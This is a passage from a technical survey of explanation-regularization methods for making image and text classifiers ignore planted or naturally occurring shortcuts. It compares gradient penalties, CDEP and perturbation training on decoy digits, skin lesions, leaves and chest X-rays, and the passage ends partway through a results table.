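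The LIME scores still carry some information, because on the clothing images they rank the networks almost exactly by accuracy. RRR has the lowest score and the highest accuracy, followed by CE, RBR, RRR-G and CDEP, and then by HINT and the unregularized network, which are practically tied on accuracy. The Grad-CAM scores don't follow this order. LIME therefore seems to give high scores even to networks that don't rely on the decoys, with differences above that baseline partly reflecting reliance. Most of RRR's remaining score is probably noise, since its accuracy equals that of the decoy-free network on both datasets. Leftover reliance is more plausible for RRR-G and CDEP on clothing, where both are more than ten points less accurate than the decoy-free network.

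### Masks that mark the wrong place

Friedrich and colleagues also ran a random-mask control, which they called arbitrary feedback. The mask was a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the object and the swatches. For CE, they randomized the pixels in that rectangle. They also tried incomplete masks, which covered half of the correct region. The table gives the gain in test accuracy over the unregularized network, in percentage points.

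| Method | Digits: arbitrary | Digits: half | Digits: correct | Clothing: arbitrary | Clothing: half | Clothing: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
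| CE | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

CDEP fails the check. On the digits it gained 17.8 points with a meaningless mask and 18.2 with a correct one, so almost none of its improvement there came from human knowledge of the decoy. With an empty mask it gained only 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The penalty seems to need some part of the image to act on, but which part hardly matters, possibly because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. A penalty on one patch, with a λ of one million, may constrain the filters that also process the corners. In visual question answering, random cues have likewise improved models about as much as cues from humans.

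For RRR, the gain depends on the mask. Correct masks gave a gain of 19.9 points. The 3.3-point gain from arbitrary masks has a standard deviation of 6.4 and may be chance. This is partial evidence on whether any gradient penalty would have helped as much, which the 2017 experiment left open. It is not conclusive because the rectangle covers background that the network hardly uses, so there may have been little to penalize there. Penalizing all gradients equally, with a λ chosen for that purpose, would be a stricter control.

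RBR lost 22 points on the digits with arbitrary masks, but the standard deviation was almost 40. Some runs probably dropped to chance level while others were fine.

The incomplete masks show a practical advantage of the gradient penalty over edited data. With half of each swatch masked, RRR kept nearly all of its gain on the digits, while CE kept only a third. Randomizing half of a swatch leaves the original shade in the other half, which the network can still use to predict the class. RRR may do better because a 5 by 5 filter that covers the unmasked half of a swatch usually covers some of the masked half too. Ghitu and colleagues also found that masks that are too small do little harm to a gradient penalty.

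### Fewer masks, and repair after training

Masks take time to draw, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with masks for random subsets of the images. RRR needed only a few dozen to overcome the decoy. CE needed considerably more, but it trained faster. Training on the digits took 96 seconds without guidance, 178 with CE, 492 with RRR and 1,009 with RBR. CE is therefore a good choice when the decoy's position is known for every image, and RRR when people have to mark it by hand.

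*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) tested a version of the digits with a swatch in all four corners and also found that a small number of masks is enough. The decoys lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Fine-tuning with masks on 189 images, about 0.4% of the training set, restored it to within 1.7 points of the original.

People often discover a shortcut only after training a model. To imitate this, Friedrich and colleagues trained the network on the decoys for 50 epochs before adding the guidance. RRR, RRR-G, HINT and CE recovered the lost accuracy, while RBR and CDEP did not. RRR's accuracy dropped at first, because the new penalty was suddenly large, and then rose sharply. Starting with a smaller λ might avoid the drop.

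In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared methods for repairing biased image classifiers and found that those based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was a newer method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which, like CE, adds altered images to the training set. A program creates these by making small changes to an image until the model's decision flips. Delzer and Bender did not test any of the six methods above.

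### Training on several attributions at once

If a penalty mainly improves the attribution it acts on, penalizing several attributions together might improve those that a single penalty misses. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tested this in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, where XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning. They summed the explanation losses, each weighted by its own λ, and used the same network and datasets.

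Another check used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, usually a black one, to the real image. On the digits, the unregularized network had a WR score of 41.3 on this attribution, and RRR alone had 0.0. Integrated Gradients is closely related to the plain input gradient, so this check is not fully independent. But it reduces the worry that the gradients are near zero only at the ten training shades, because on a path from black the swatch passes through many of the shades in between.

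Combining RRR with RRR-G lowered the Grad-CAM score on the digits to 3.1 while keeping the input-gradient score at 0.0. With RBR added as well, the LIME score was still 27.9, compared with 32.1 for RRR alone. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting take the scores that remain after single-method training as a sign that the network still relies on wrong reasons. They also say the attribution methods themselves are in doubt, because combined training did not bring every score to zero. The accuracy results fit the second explanation better. The three-way combination reached 98.3% on the digits and 88.4% on the clothes, slightly below RRR alone on both, so lowering the remaining scores did not remove any reliance that was reducing accuracy.

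Adding HINT to RRR had a more mixed effect. On the clothing images, the pair reached 89.4% accuracy, the same as RRR alone, even though HINT alone had failed there. On the digits, the pair had better (lower) Grad-CAM and LIME scores than RRR alone, at 5.3 and 27.4, even though neither method trains on LIME. But it made nearly five times as many mistakes, with 94.4% accuracy compared with 98.8% for RRR alone.

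## Harder decoys: colour, and half of the image

In the experiments so far, the decoy was a small patch near the edge of the image, and a mask could cover it exactly. Two later studies used decoys that are harder to separate from the object. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gave each class of digits its own colour, so the decoy lay on the same pixels as the digit. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) filled half of every image with a decoy. The gradient penalty, which had worked well on corner patches, did not help on the coloured digits and left many errors on the half-image decoy.

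### Scoring a group of pixels

Rieger and colleagues introduced CDEP, one of the six methods compared in the previous section. Its attribution method, contextual decomposition, gives a single score to a group of inputs, such as all the pixels in a patch. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended this method from recurrent text networks to neural networks in general.

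The method runs the network once and splits the value of every unit into two parts. The first part, β, comes from the marked group, and the second, γ, comes from everything else. The two always add up to the unit's ordinary value. In a linear or convolutional layer with weights W and bias b, the marked part becomes

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

and γ′ is Wγ plus the rest of the bias. At a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the rules are

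β′ = ReLU(β) and γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the method passes on the β and γ of that value. At the last layer, β is the group's score for each class.

For example, suppose the marked pixels add 2 to a unit that has no bias, and the other pixels subtract 3. The total is −1, so the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero. Contextual decomposition still gives the marked pixels a score of 2 and the rest a score of −2. It can show an influence even when the gradient is zero, but the exact scores depend on a convention for dividing the output. Singh, Murdoch and Yu changed their rules for biases and ReLUs because an earlier version performed poorly on large image networks.

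In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) tested the scores on simulated data in which a single known frequency determined the class. Contextual decomposition failed to rank that frequency highest 0.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for Integrated Gradients. The networks had only three layers, so the test gives little evidence about larger ones.

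CDEP adds the following term to the cross-entropy:

λ Σ_i Σ_S |β(x_i, S) − target|

Here i runs over the training examples and S over the marked groups. The target is zero for a group the network should ignore. Computing β takes about as long as an ordinary prediction. Training on it needs only first derivatives, whereas a gradient penalty needs second derivatives because training differentiates a gradient.

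### Colour has no location of its own

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on ColorMNIST, where every digit class has a distinct colour in training. At test time the colours are inverted, so a network that uses only colour gets every answer wrong.

A mask doesn't help when the decoy is the digit's colour, because any mask that covered the colour would also cover the digit. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) describes a network that mistook a 0 for a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the training set's 9s. The Grad-CAM heat map highlighted the digit, where a person would want it, so someone asked to correct the map would have had nothing to mark.

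Rieger and colleagues therefore replaced the mask with a general rule. Because a single pixel shows only colour and it takes a group of pixels to show a shape, they penalized the contextual decomposition scores of single pixels, sampling them from where digits usually appear. They compared this with the gradient penalty and with a penalty on expected gradients, a modified form of Integrated Gradients. The table shows average test accuracy over 30 runs, with the ordinary corner swatches for comparison.

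| Decoy | Unpenalized | CDEP | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Corner swatch | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

The gradient penalty made no difference on the coloured digits, as one would expect if a pixel's gradient mixes shape and colour. Changing a digit's pixels affects the network's output whether it uses shape or colour, so shrinking those gradients does not favour shape. With expected gradients, accuracy reached 10%, which is chance level, and only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image.

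CDEP shifted the network towards shape, since a network that used only colour would have scored zero. But 31% is far from solving the task, and *Right for the Right Concept* calls it only a slight improvement and objects that the single-pixel rule is specific to this task. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to a single colour channel would solve the problem easily. They kept the colours to measure how much the network relied on them.

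With corner swatches, all three penalties worked about equally well, so a comparison on swatches alone would have missed the difference between the methods.

Colour remains difficult in newer tests. When the shortcut was a localized patch or a strongly correlated background, Dembinsky and colleagues got their clearest improvements by also training the network on copies of the images that showed only the object. This worked less well when the shortcut was a colour cast over the whole image, because the cast covers the object too. Attribution penalties did relatively better on the colour cast than on the other shortcuts, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

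### Planted words in film reviews

Rieger and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on three altered versions of the dataset.

In the first version, positive sentences contained the word "text" and negative ones the word "video", inserted at random positions. CDEP raised accuracy on test sentences without this bias from 56.6% to 75.4%. In the second, the articles "the" and "a" indicated the class, and CDEP raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.2%. In the third, "he" and "she" indicated the class in about 2% of the training data, and CDEP raised accuracy on test sentences containing those pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%.

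These are large gains but not full recoveries. In 2018, Singh and colleagues used the same public LSTM code on the original sentences and reached 86.2%. Against that figure, CDEP recovered about 19 of the 30 points lost to the planted words, and 10 of the 28 lost to the articles. Rieger and colleagues compared CDEP only with unpenalized training here, so the results don't show whether a gradient penalty would have done as well, or whether deleting the planted words would have been enough.

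### A decoy that fills half of the image

Heo and colleagues built a version of Decoy-MNIST in which half of each image shows the digit and the other half shows a simple colour pattern that reveals the label. The two halves swap sides at random, so a network cannot learn to ignore a fixed region. In the validation and test images, the pattern instead corresponds to a randomly chosen incorrect label.

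This test is severe because a network that used only the decoy would be wrong every time. Learning to rule out the digit the decoy indicates would help very little, since nine other digits would remain. The network was fully connected, with hidden layers of 512 units. Each result is an average over three runs, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the ten digits.

Without guidance, average accuracy was 15.1% and worst-group accuracy was 10.5%. The gradient penalty raised these to 72.5% and 46.2%, but the model still misclassified more than half of the worst digit's images. CDEP did not help, with average and worst-group accuracies of 14.5% and 10.0%.

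Heo and colleagues made the decoy this large because every method did equally well on the version Rieger and colleagues used. They attribute CDEP's failure to the much larger number of misleading pixels. Their choice of λ may also have contributed, since they tried values only up to 1,000, whereas Friedrich and colleagues needed one million for CDEP on the digits. Differences in implementation could account for some of that gap.

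The figures for the gradient penalty are somewhat uncertain. A separate table in the same paper, which varies λ, gives a best average accuracy of 64.1%, with a worst-group accuracy of 28.1% at the same λ. The main results list the same accuracies and standard deviations for Group DRO, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Group DRO doing that well would be surprising, because its groups here are the digit classes and the decoy reveals the label in all of them. On either set of figures, the gradient penalty does far worse than it did on swatches.

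### A zero gradient does not mean no reliance

A gradient penalty can miss reliance that shows only between the training examples, as noted earlier, and a simple function shows how complete that reliance can be. Let d be the shade of a decoy, from 0 to 1, and suppose a network computes the log-odds of the positive class as

logit(d) = −5 + 50 ReLU(d − 0.4) − 50 ReLU(d − 0.6)

In training, every negative example has d = 0 and every positive example has d = 1. At d = 0 both ReLU terms are zero, so the logit is −5 and the probability of the positive class is 0.007. At d = 1 the two terms are 30 and 20, so the logit is 5 and the probability is 0.993.

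The function is flat below 0.4 and above 0.6 and changes only in between. Its gradient is therefore exactly zero at both training shades, so the penalty is zero for any λ. The cross-entropy is only 0.007 per example. Yet changing the decoy from 0 to 1, with everything else fixed, raises the probability from 0.007 to 0.993.

Trained networks can behave similarly. Heo and colleagues fitted a three-layer network to points in a plane and penalized the gradient along the vertical axis, which the network was supposed to ignore. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between the points, so vertical position still affected the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

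They also derived a bound for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, like the function above. If the gradients for the masked inputs are zero at every training point, the change in output when those inputs move by Δx scales with

(‖v‖² + ‖W‖²) · ‖Δx‖

where W and v are the weights of the two layers. A zero gradient therefore limits reliance only if the weights are small. This helps explain why weight decay mattered so much in the experiments of Ghitu and colleagues. The drawback is that small weights also make it harder to learn the digits themselves.

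### Training on perturbed decoys

Heo and colleagues proposed changing the masked pixels during training and requiring the network to give the correct label anyway. Their loss is

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, α is a weight, and the mask m is 1 on the decoy and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so ε changes only the decoy. The maximum is over all changes of at most κ per pixel. Like the counterexamples in the previous section, this method uses a human mask but no attribution.

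The flat-gradient function shows why κ has to be large. With κ = 0.3, the decoy of a negative example can reach only 0.3, where the output is still unchanged. With κ = 1, it can reach 1, and the example's loss rises from 0.007 to 5.0.

Finding the worst change exactly usually takes too much computation in a real network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the decoy several times and averages the losses. An adversarial version starts from the original image and takes seven steps, each in a direction that increases the loss, staying within the limit κ. It usually finds a more harmful change than random noise does, but it can miss the worst one.

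The third approximation, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each unit could take, layer by layer. The loss then combines the lowest possible logit for the correct class with the highest possible logits for the others. The resulting bound always covers the worst case, but it can be far too loose. In the flat-gradient function, letting d vary from 0 to 1 gives a range of 0 to 30 for the first ReLU term and 0 to 20 for the second. Treating the terms separately puts the logit between −25 and 25, but the true range is −5 to 5 because the two terms rise together. Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

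| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Random perturbation | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| Adversarial perturbation and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 |

Adversarial perturbation and interval bounds each did about as well as the gradient penalty, and combining either with the penalty nearly solved the task. The combined methods must have removed almost all harmful reliance on the decoy, because the decoy indicated the wrong digit in the test images. Heo and colleagues did not include a random-mask control, but it is hard to see how random masks could produce 97% on this test.

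With adversarial perturbation alone, average accuracy was 19.1% at a perturbation size of 0.1, 62.5% at 1, 74.6% at 2 and 57.0% at 5. The low accuracy at 0.1 fits the flat-gradient example, where small changes reveal nothing. With a gradient penalty added, accuracy was more than 93% at every size from 1 to 5. Both parts were necessary, because accuracy fell to about 60% when the perturbation was tiny and to about 75% when λ was tiny.

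To see why combining the two methods helps, Heo and colleagues measured gradients on the training images. The median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval bounds, but the penalty had shrunk the digit's gradients too. Relative to the gradient on the digit, the decoy's gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and only 0.05 with interval bounds. Judged only by its guided attribution, the network trained with the penalty would seem to ignore the decoy almost completely. Interval bounds preserved the network's response to the digit but left some response to the decoy, so each method made up for the other's weakness.

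Other attributions gave worse results as training signals. Penalizing Integrated Gradients reached only 26.7%, even though in the flat-gradient example their sum along a path from d = 0 to d = 1 would equal the full change in the logit. Penalizing an attribution that can detect reliance therefore may not be a good way to remove it. In a small transformer, guiding the attention maps raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.0%, compared with 64.6% for adversarial perturbation.

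These methods slow training. In the study's timings on skin images, one of its real datasets, the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training and interval bounds took 2.2 times as long. Adversarial perturbation took 4.9 times as long, or 7.0 times with the gradient penalty added.

The stricter penalty of Ghitu and colleagues merges the two ideas into one term. It penalizes the largest gradient found on the masked pixels anywhere within a distance ε of the training image:

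λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

If this gradient never exceeds δ, moving the masked pixels a distance ε can change the output by at most δε. The flat-gradient function would still incur no penalty if ε were below 0.4, so ε has to be fairly large here too. Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum with random samples, a gradient-based search or a guaranteed upper bound. They report that their penalty beat earlier methods on all their datasets, by about 6 percentage points of accuracy on average.

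### What Heo and colleagues proved

Two theorems in the paper compare gradient penalties with perturbation. Both concern a regression with two inputs, where x₂ is the shortcut. They assume that the function f comes from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how similar the outputs are at two inputs x and z:

k(x, z) = exp(−½ Σ_i (x_i − z_i)² / θ_i²)

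The length scale θ_i is roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably along input i. Heo and colleagues give 1/θ_i² a gamma distribution with mean a/b, so a small a/b makes the functions very smooth.

Theorem 1 describes a perfectly successful gradient penalty, with ∂f/∂x₂ = 0 at every training point. It gives a lower bound on the effect of moving the shortcut by δ:

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δa/b) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

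Θ means "of the same order as". The bound grows with δ and with a/b, so the effect stays small only if the functions are smooth. The bound is better read as a statement about scaling than as an inequality that always holds. For instance, if every training label were zero, the fitted function would be zero everywhere, and moving x₂ would change nothing.

Theorem 2 gives an upper bound for training with perturbations:

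|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · (a/b) · δ_max · f_max

Here f_max is the largest value of the function, and δ_max is the largest distance along x₂ between any input and its nearest training point. C is the largest distance along x₂ between any input and the nearest input where the loss is small. If perturbation makes the loss small everywhere, C is zero and so is the bound, even if the functions are not smooth. The theorems explain the experiments but don't guarantee the same result for a real network, because neural networks are not Gaussian processes.

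Proposition 1 concerns a weakness of random perturbation when the decoy has many pixels. It assumes a linear model in which D decoy inputs all equal the label y, and one core input equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each decoy input. The resulting weights are

1/(D + K) for each decoy input, and K/(D + K) for the core input.

With K = 4, which matches the noise in the linear example at the start of the report, the core input has a weight of 0.8 when there is one decoy input, 0.2 when there are 16 (the number of pixels in a swatch), and 0.01 when there are 392 (half of a 28 by 28 image). Each decoy pixel is noisy, but the model can average hundreds of them to recover the label almost perfectly.

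Heo and colleagues use this result to motivate adding a gradient penalty, but in a linear model the penalty has the same weakness. Independent noise of variance σ² on an input raises the expected squared error by σ² times that input's squared weight, the same amount that a gradient penalty with λ = σ² adds. The large benefit of combining the methods must therefore depend on the network being nonlinear. In the linear case, it would help to shift all decoy pixels by the same random amount, because averaging would not cancel the noise and the core weight would stay at 0.8 for any number of pixels.

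### One name, several datasets

Researchers have used the name Decoy-MNIST for quite different tests. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021), in *Correcting Classification*, put a swatch in all four corners, while others used one corner or half of the image. The networks also differed. The last column shows test accuracy without guidance.

| Study | Decoy | Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Swatch in one corner | Fully connected | 55 |
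| Rieger and colleagues | Swatch in one corner | Convolutional | 60.1 |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth | Swatches in all four corners | Bayesian convolutional | 72.5 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Swatch in one corner | Convolutional | 78.9 |
| Heo and colleagues | Half of the image, with a wrong label at test | Fully connected | 15.1 |

The type of decoy does not explain all of these differences. Two convolutional networks differ by almost 19 points even though the decoy for both was a swatch in one corner of the image. Training time also varied. Bekkemoen and Langseth trained for one epoch before adding guidance, and Friedrich and colleagues for 50.

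Neither scores nor gains are therefore comparable across papers. An accuracy of 72.5% is the unguided result in one study and the result with the gradient penalty in another. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 57 points on the half-image decoy, but the model still misclassified more than a quarter of the images. In the study by Friedrich and colleagues, the penalty raised accuracy by only 20 points, but the model misclassified only about 1% of the images.

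## Skin lesions, plant leaves and chest X-rays: shortcuts in real images

A shortcut in medical or plant images comes with the data, unlike a decoy. Researchers often discover it late and cannot be sure it is the only one. They also have to build a shifted test set from the images they have. Explanation regularization gives smaller and less consistent gains on these datasets than on decoys. Results differ between studies partly because researchers tested their networks in different ways.

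### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes images of skin lesions with their diagnoses. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of them, 19,372 benign and 2,282 cancerous. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch beside the lesion, and none of the cancerous images do, so in this dataset a patch always indicates a benign lesion. A program masked the patches by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour was far from that of light skin, so nobody had to draw the masks by hand.

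The model was VGG16, a convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs, with only its last layers retrained. The table gives AUC and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged lesions that are cancerous) and recall (the share of cancerous lesions that are flagged).

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
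|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Unpenalized, no patched images in training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

CDEP raised F1 by 0.05 on the images without patches. Leaving the patched images out of training raised it by 0.03, so CDEP's penalty added little beyond that. The gradient penalty made performance worse, but the comparison was unfair. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate with it, and they could not search widely for a good λ.

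Every network had a higher AUC on all images than on those without patches, even the one trained without patched images. Heo and colleagues point out that patched images tend to show the lesion at a smaller scale. Patched images may therefore be easier to classify for reasons other than the patch, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a network uses the patch.

Friedrich and colleagues also used VGG16, but tested it only on images without patches. The unregularized network reached 88.4% accuracy, and none of their six guidance methods did better. Five scored between 87.5% and 88.4%, and RBR scored 80.3%. But the wrong-reason scores mostly fell. RRR-G lowered the score on Grad-CAM, the attribution it guides, from 35.2 to 0.9, and the score on LIME from 63.6 to 34.7. RRR lowered the LIME score only to 58.9, and counterexamples barely changed any scores. Friedrich and colleagues conclude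 that guidance can improve a network's explanations even when its accuracy stays the same.

Heo and colleagues trained a smaller convolutional network from scratch and measured accuracy separately for benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions with one, and cancers. Their unguided network correctly classified only 55.9% of the benign lesions without a patch. The gradient penalty raised this to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%.

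### Why the three studies disagree

The test images partly explain why the study by Friedrich and colleagues found no accuracy gain. In training images without patches, a network has to separate 2,282 cancers from about 9,700 benign lesions using the lesions themselves. A test set without patches poses the same problem in the same proportions, so a network could rely completely on patches whenever they appear and lose no accuracy on this test. The lack of a gain therefore does not show that the networks in the study ignored the patches. In Decoy-MNIST, by contrast, the swatch stays in the test images and indicates the wrong digit.

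Patches can still affect where a network sets the boundary between the classes. Because cancers are rare, Rieger and colleagues gave both classes equal total weight in the loss. With that weighting, cancers outweigh benign lesions by two to one among images without a patch, so a network that uses patches will be biased towards predicting cancer when there is no patch. A network that ignores patches does not have this source of bias. The group accuracies in the study by Heo and colleagues fit this pattern, since guidance reduced errors on benign lesions and increased them on cancers.

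Whether such a move looks like progress depends on the metric. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the group accuracies and image counts, assuming that exactly half of the benign images have a patch. The worst-group figure can be lower than every group average because the worst group is selected in each run before averaging across runs.

| Training | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, patch (%) | Cancer (%) | Worst group (%) | Accuracy without patches (%) | F1 without patches |
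|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 55.9 | 60 | 0.43 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 66 | 0.42 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 70 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial perturbation and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 70 | 0.47 |

The gradient penalty improved both accuracy and worst-group accuracy. However, its F1 was slightly lower than with no guidance, and the share of missed cancers rose from 20% to 37%. Accuracy is the least informative of these measures, because a model that called every lesion benign would score 81% on the images without patches.

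The average accuracy on the two patch-free groups is a useful check because moving errors from one group to the other leaves it roughly unchanged. It was 67.8% without guidance, 65.2% with the gradient penalty and 67.2% with CDEP. Only the combination of adversarial perturbation and the gradient penalty clearly improved it, to 70.0%. Raising the score threshold at which the ordinary network classifies a lesion as cancerous might have produced much of the gain in worst-group accuracy without any masks.

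Heo and colleagues suggest that CDEP did worse in their tests than in those of Rieger and colleagues partly because they did not pretrain their network on other photographs and partly because they used a different metric.

### Painting over the patch

To test directly whether the networks relied on the patch, Heo and colleagues took benign images with a patch and filled the patch with its average value, so that it looked more like plain skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with adversarial perturbation, from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for the one trained with both interval bounds and the gradient penalty.

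All three networks had been trained to ignore the patch, but removing it still changed many of their answers. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs, with standard deviations between 10 and 17 points. Heo and colleagues did not report results for the same edit on the unguided network, so the figures don't show how much the training reduced reliance on the patch. Dismissing a cancer because a patch lies beside it would be the more dangerous mistake. The dataset has no images of cancers with patches, but researchers could create some by pasting patches onto the existing cancer images.

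Masking the patches also leaves other shortcuts in place. Friedrich and colleagues found that a Grad-CAM map from a network trained with RRR highlighted the dark corners of the image. They had not known about this possible shortcut, and because of it they left the ISIC images out of their remaining experiments. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors often place a ruler next to a lesion they believe is cancerous. In a rough count, 13% of images of cancerous lesions and 5% of images of benign ones contained some kind of measure, and heat maps from both the penalized and the unpenalized network highlighted the rulers. Heat maps can wrongly suggest a shortcut, so both findings need to be checked by editing the images.

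### Leaves and everyday objects

The plant dataset contains images of leaves, about half of them infected with a fungal leaf spot. Earlier researchers had found that networks used the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so Heo and colleagues masked the background. The only groups are healthy and infected leaves.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 71.3 | 54.8 |
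| Gradient penalty | 72.4 | 68.2 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 81.7 | 80.1 |

The gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points and average accuracy by only 1, so again it mostly evened out the errors between the two classes. The best combination raised the average by 10 points as well.

Heo and colleagues had no leaf photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of ordinary test images with the average pixel value of the training set. This removes the shortcut but also makes the images unlike any in the training data, and an ordinary network may fail on them for that reason alone. Methods that perturb the background during training have an advantage here because their training images were similar. With strong random noise in the background, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for the unguided network,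 34.8% with the gradient penalty, and 50.8% with both the gradient penalty and adversarial perturbation.

The same study includes a small set of everyday photographs, about 600 images in six classes, with human-approved masks of irrelevant regions. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 96.4% to 88.3%. Adding noise to the irrelevant regions reduced accuracy by 8.9 points for the unguided network and 6.1 for the penalized one, but the penalized network was still less accurate on the noisy images, at 82.2% against 87.5%. Combining the penalty with adversarial perturbation gave an accuracy of 94.6% on the originals and 93.8% with noise.

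### Counting crosses

For skin lesions, the wrong-reason scores and accuracy did not change together, which raises the question of whether attribution on the right region has much to do with generalization. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They initially expected networks that generalize well to also have attributions on the right anatomy.

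Their masks mark the region that a network should use. They compared four ways of discouraging it from using the rest of the image:

- *RRR* is the familiar gradient penalty, applied outside the mask.
- *GradMask* penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class outputs there.
- *ActDiff* makes a copy of each image in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, and penalizes the distance between the network's internal activations for the copy and for the original.
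- The *adversarial* method trains a second network to tell from those activations whether an image was shuffled, and trains the classifier to make this impossible.

If h(x) stands for the activations near the end of the network and x̃ for the shuffled copy, the ActDiff loss is

L = L_task(f(x), y) + λ · ‖h(x̃) − h(x)‖

ActDiff and the adversarial method do not use attributions, so strictly they are not ER methods. As a control, Viviano and colleagues trained a network only on the shuffled copies, with no added penalty, and tested it on complete images.

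The first task is artificial. Each image contains one or two crosses in random positions, and the network has to tell how many there are. A small box sits in the bottom right corner when there are two crosses and in the bottom left when there is one. In the validation and test images the sides are swapped, so a network that uses only the box ranks every pair of images wrongly and has an AUC of 0.

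The unguided network relied on the box. The control network and the one trained with ActDiff learned to count crosses. The adversarially trained network did too, but with more difficulty. GradMask and RRR stopped the network from depending on the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best performance. On this task, networks whose attributions overlapped more with the crosses tended to generalize better.

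### X-rays in which the hospital or the view predicts disease

Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real X-rays. In the site task, the network must detect an enlarged heart in images from two sources, the PadChest collection and the NIH. In training, 90% of the diseased patients came from PadChest, while in the validation and test images, 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two sources differ visibly.

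In the view task, the network detects pneumonia in X-rays taken with the beam passing through the patient either from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and at test, 90% came from the other. The masks for this task were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

The comparison between an attribution and a mask used only the attribution's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contains. The score was the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. Two regions of 1,000 pixels that share 500 have an IoU of 500/1,500, or 0.33. If the mask covers a share m of the image, a random attribution scores about m/(2 − m), which is 0.33 for a mask covering half the image and 0.05 for one covering a tenth. IoU values from the two tasks are therefore not comparable.

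The table shows averages over ten runs. The IoU scores use Integrated Gradients, which none of the methods used in training. "No link" means the site or view did not predict disease in any of the data.

| Training | Site: AUC | Site: IoU | Site: AUC, no link | View: AUC | View: IoU | View: AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
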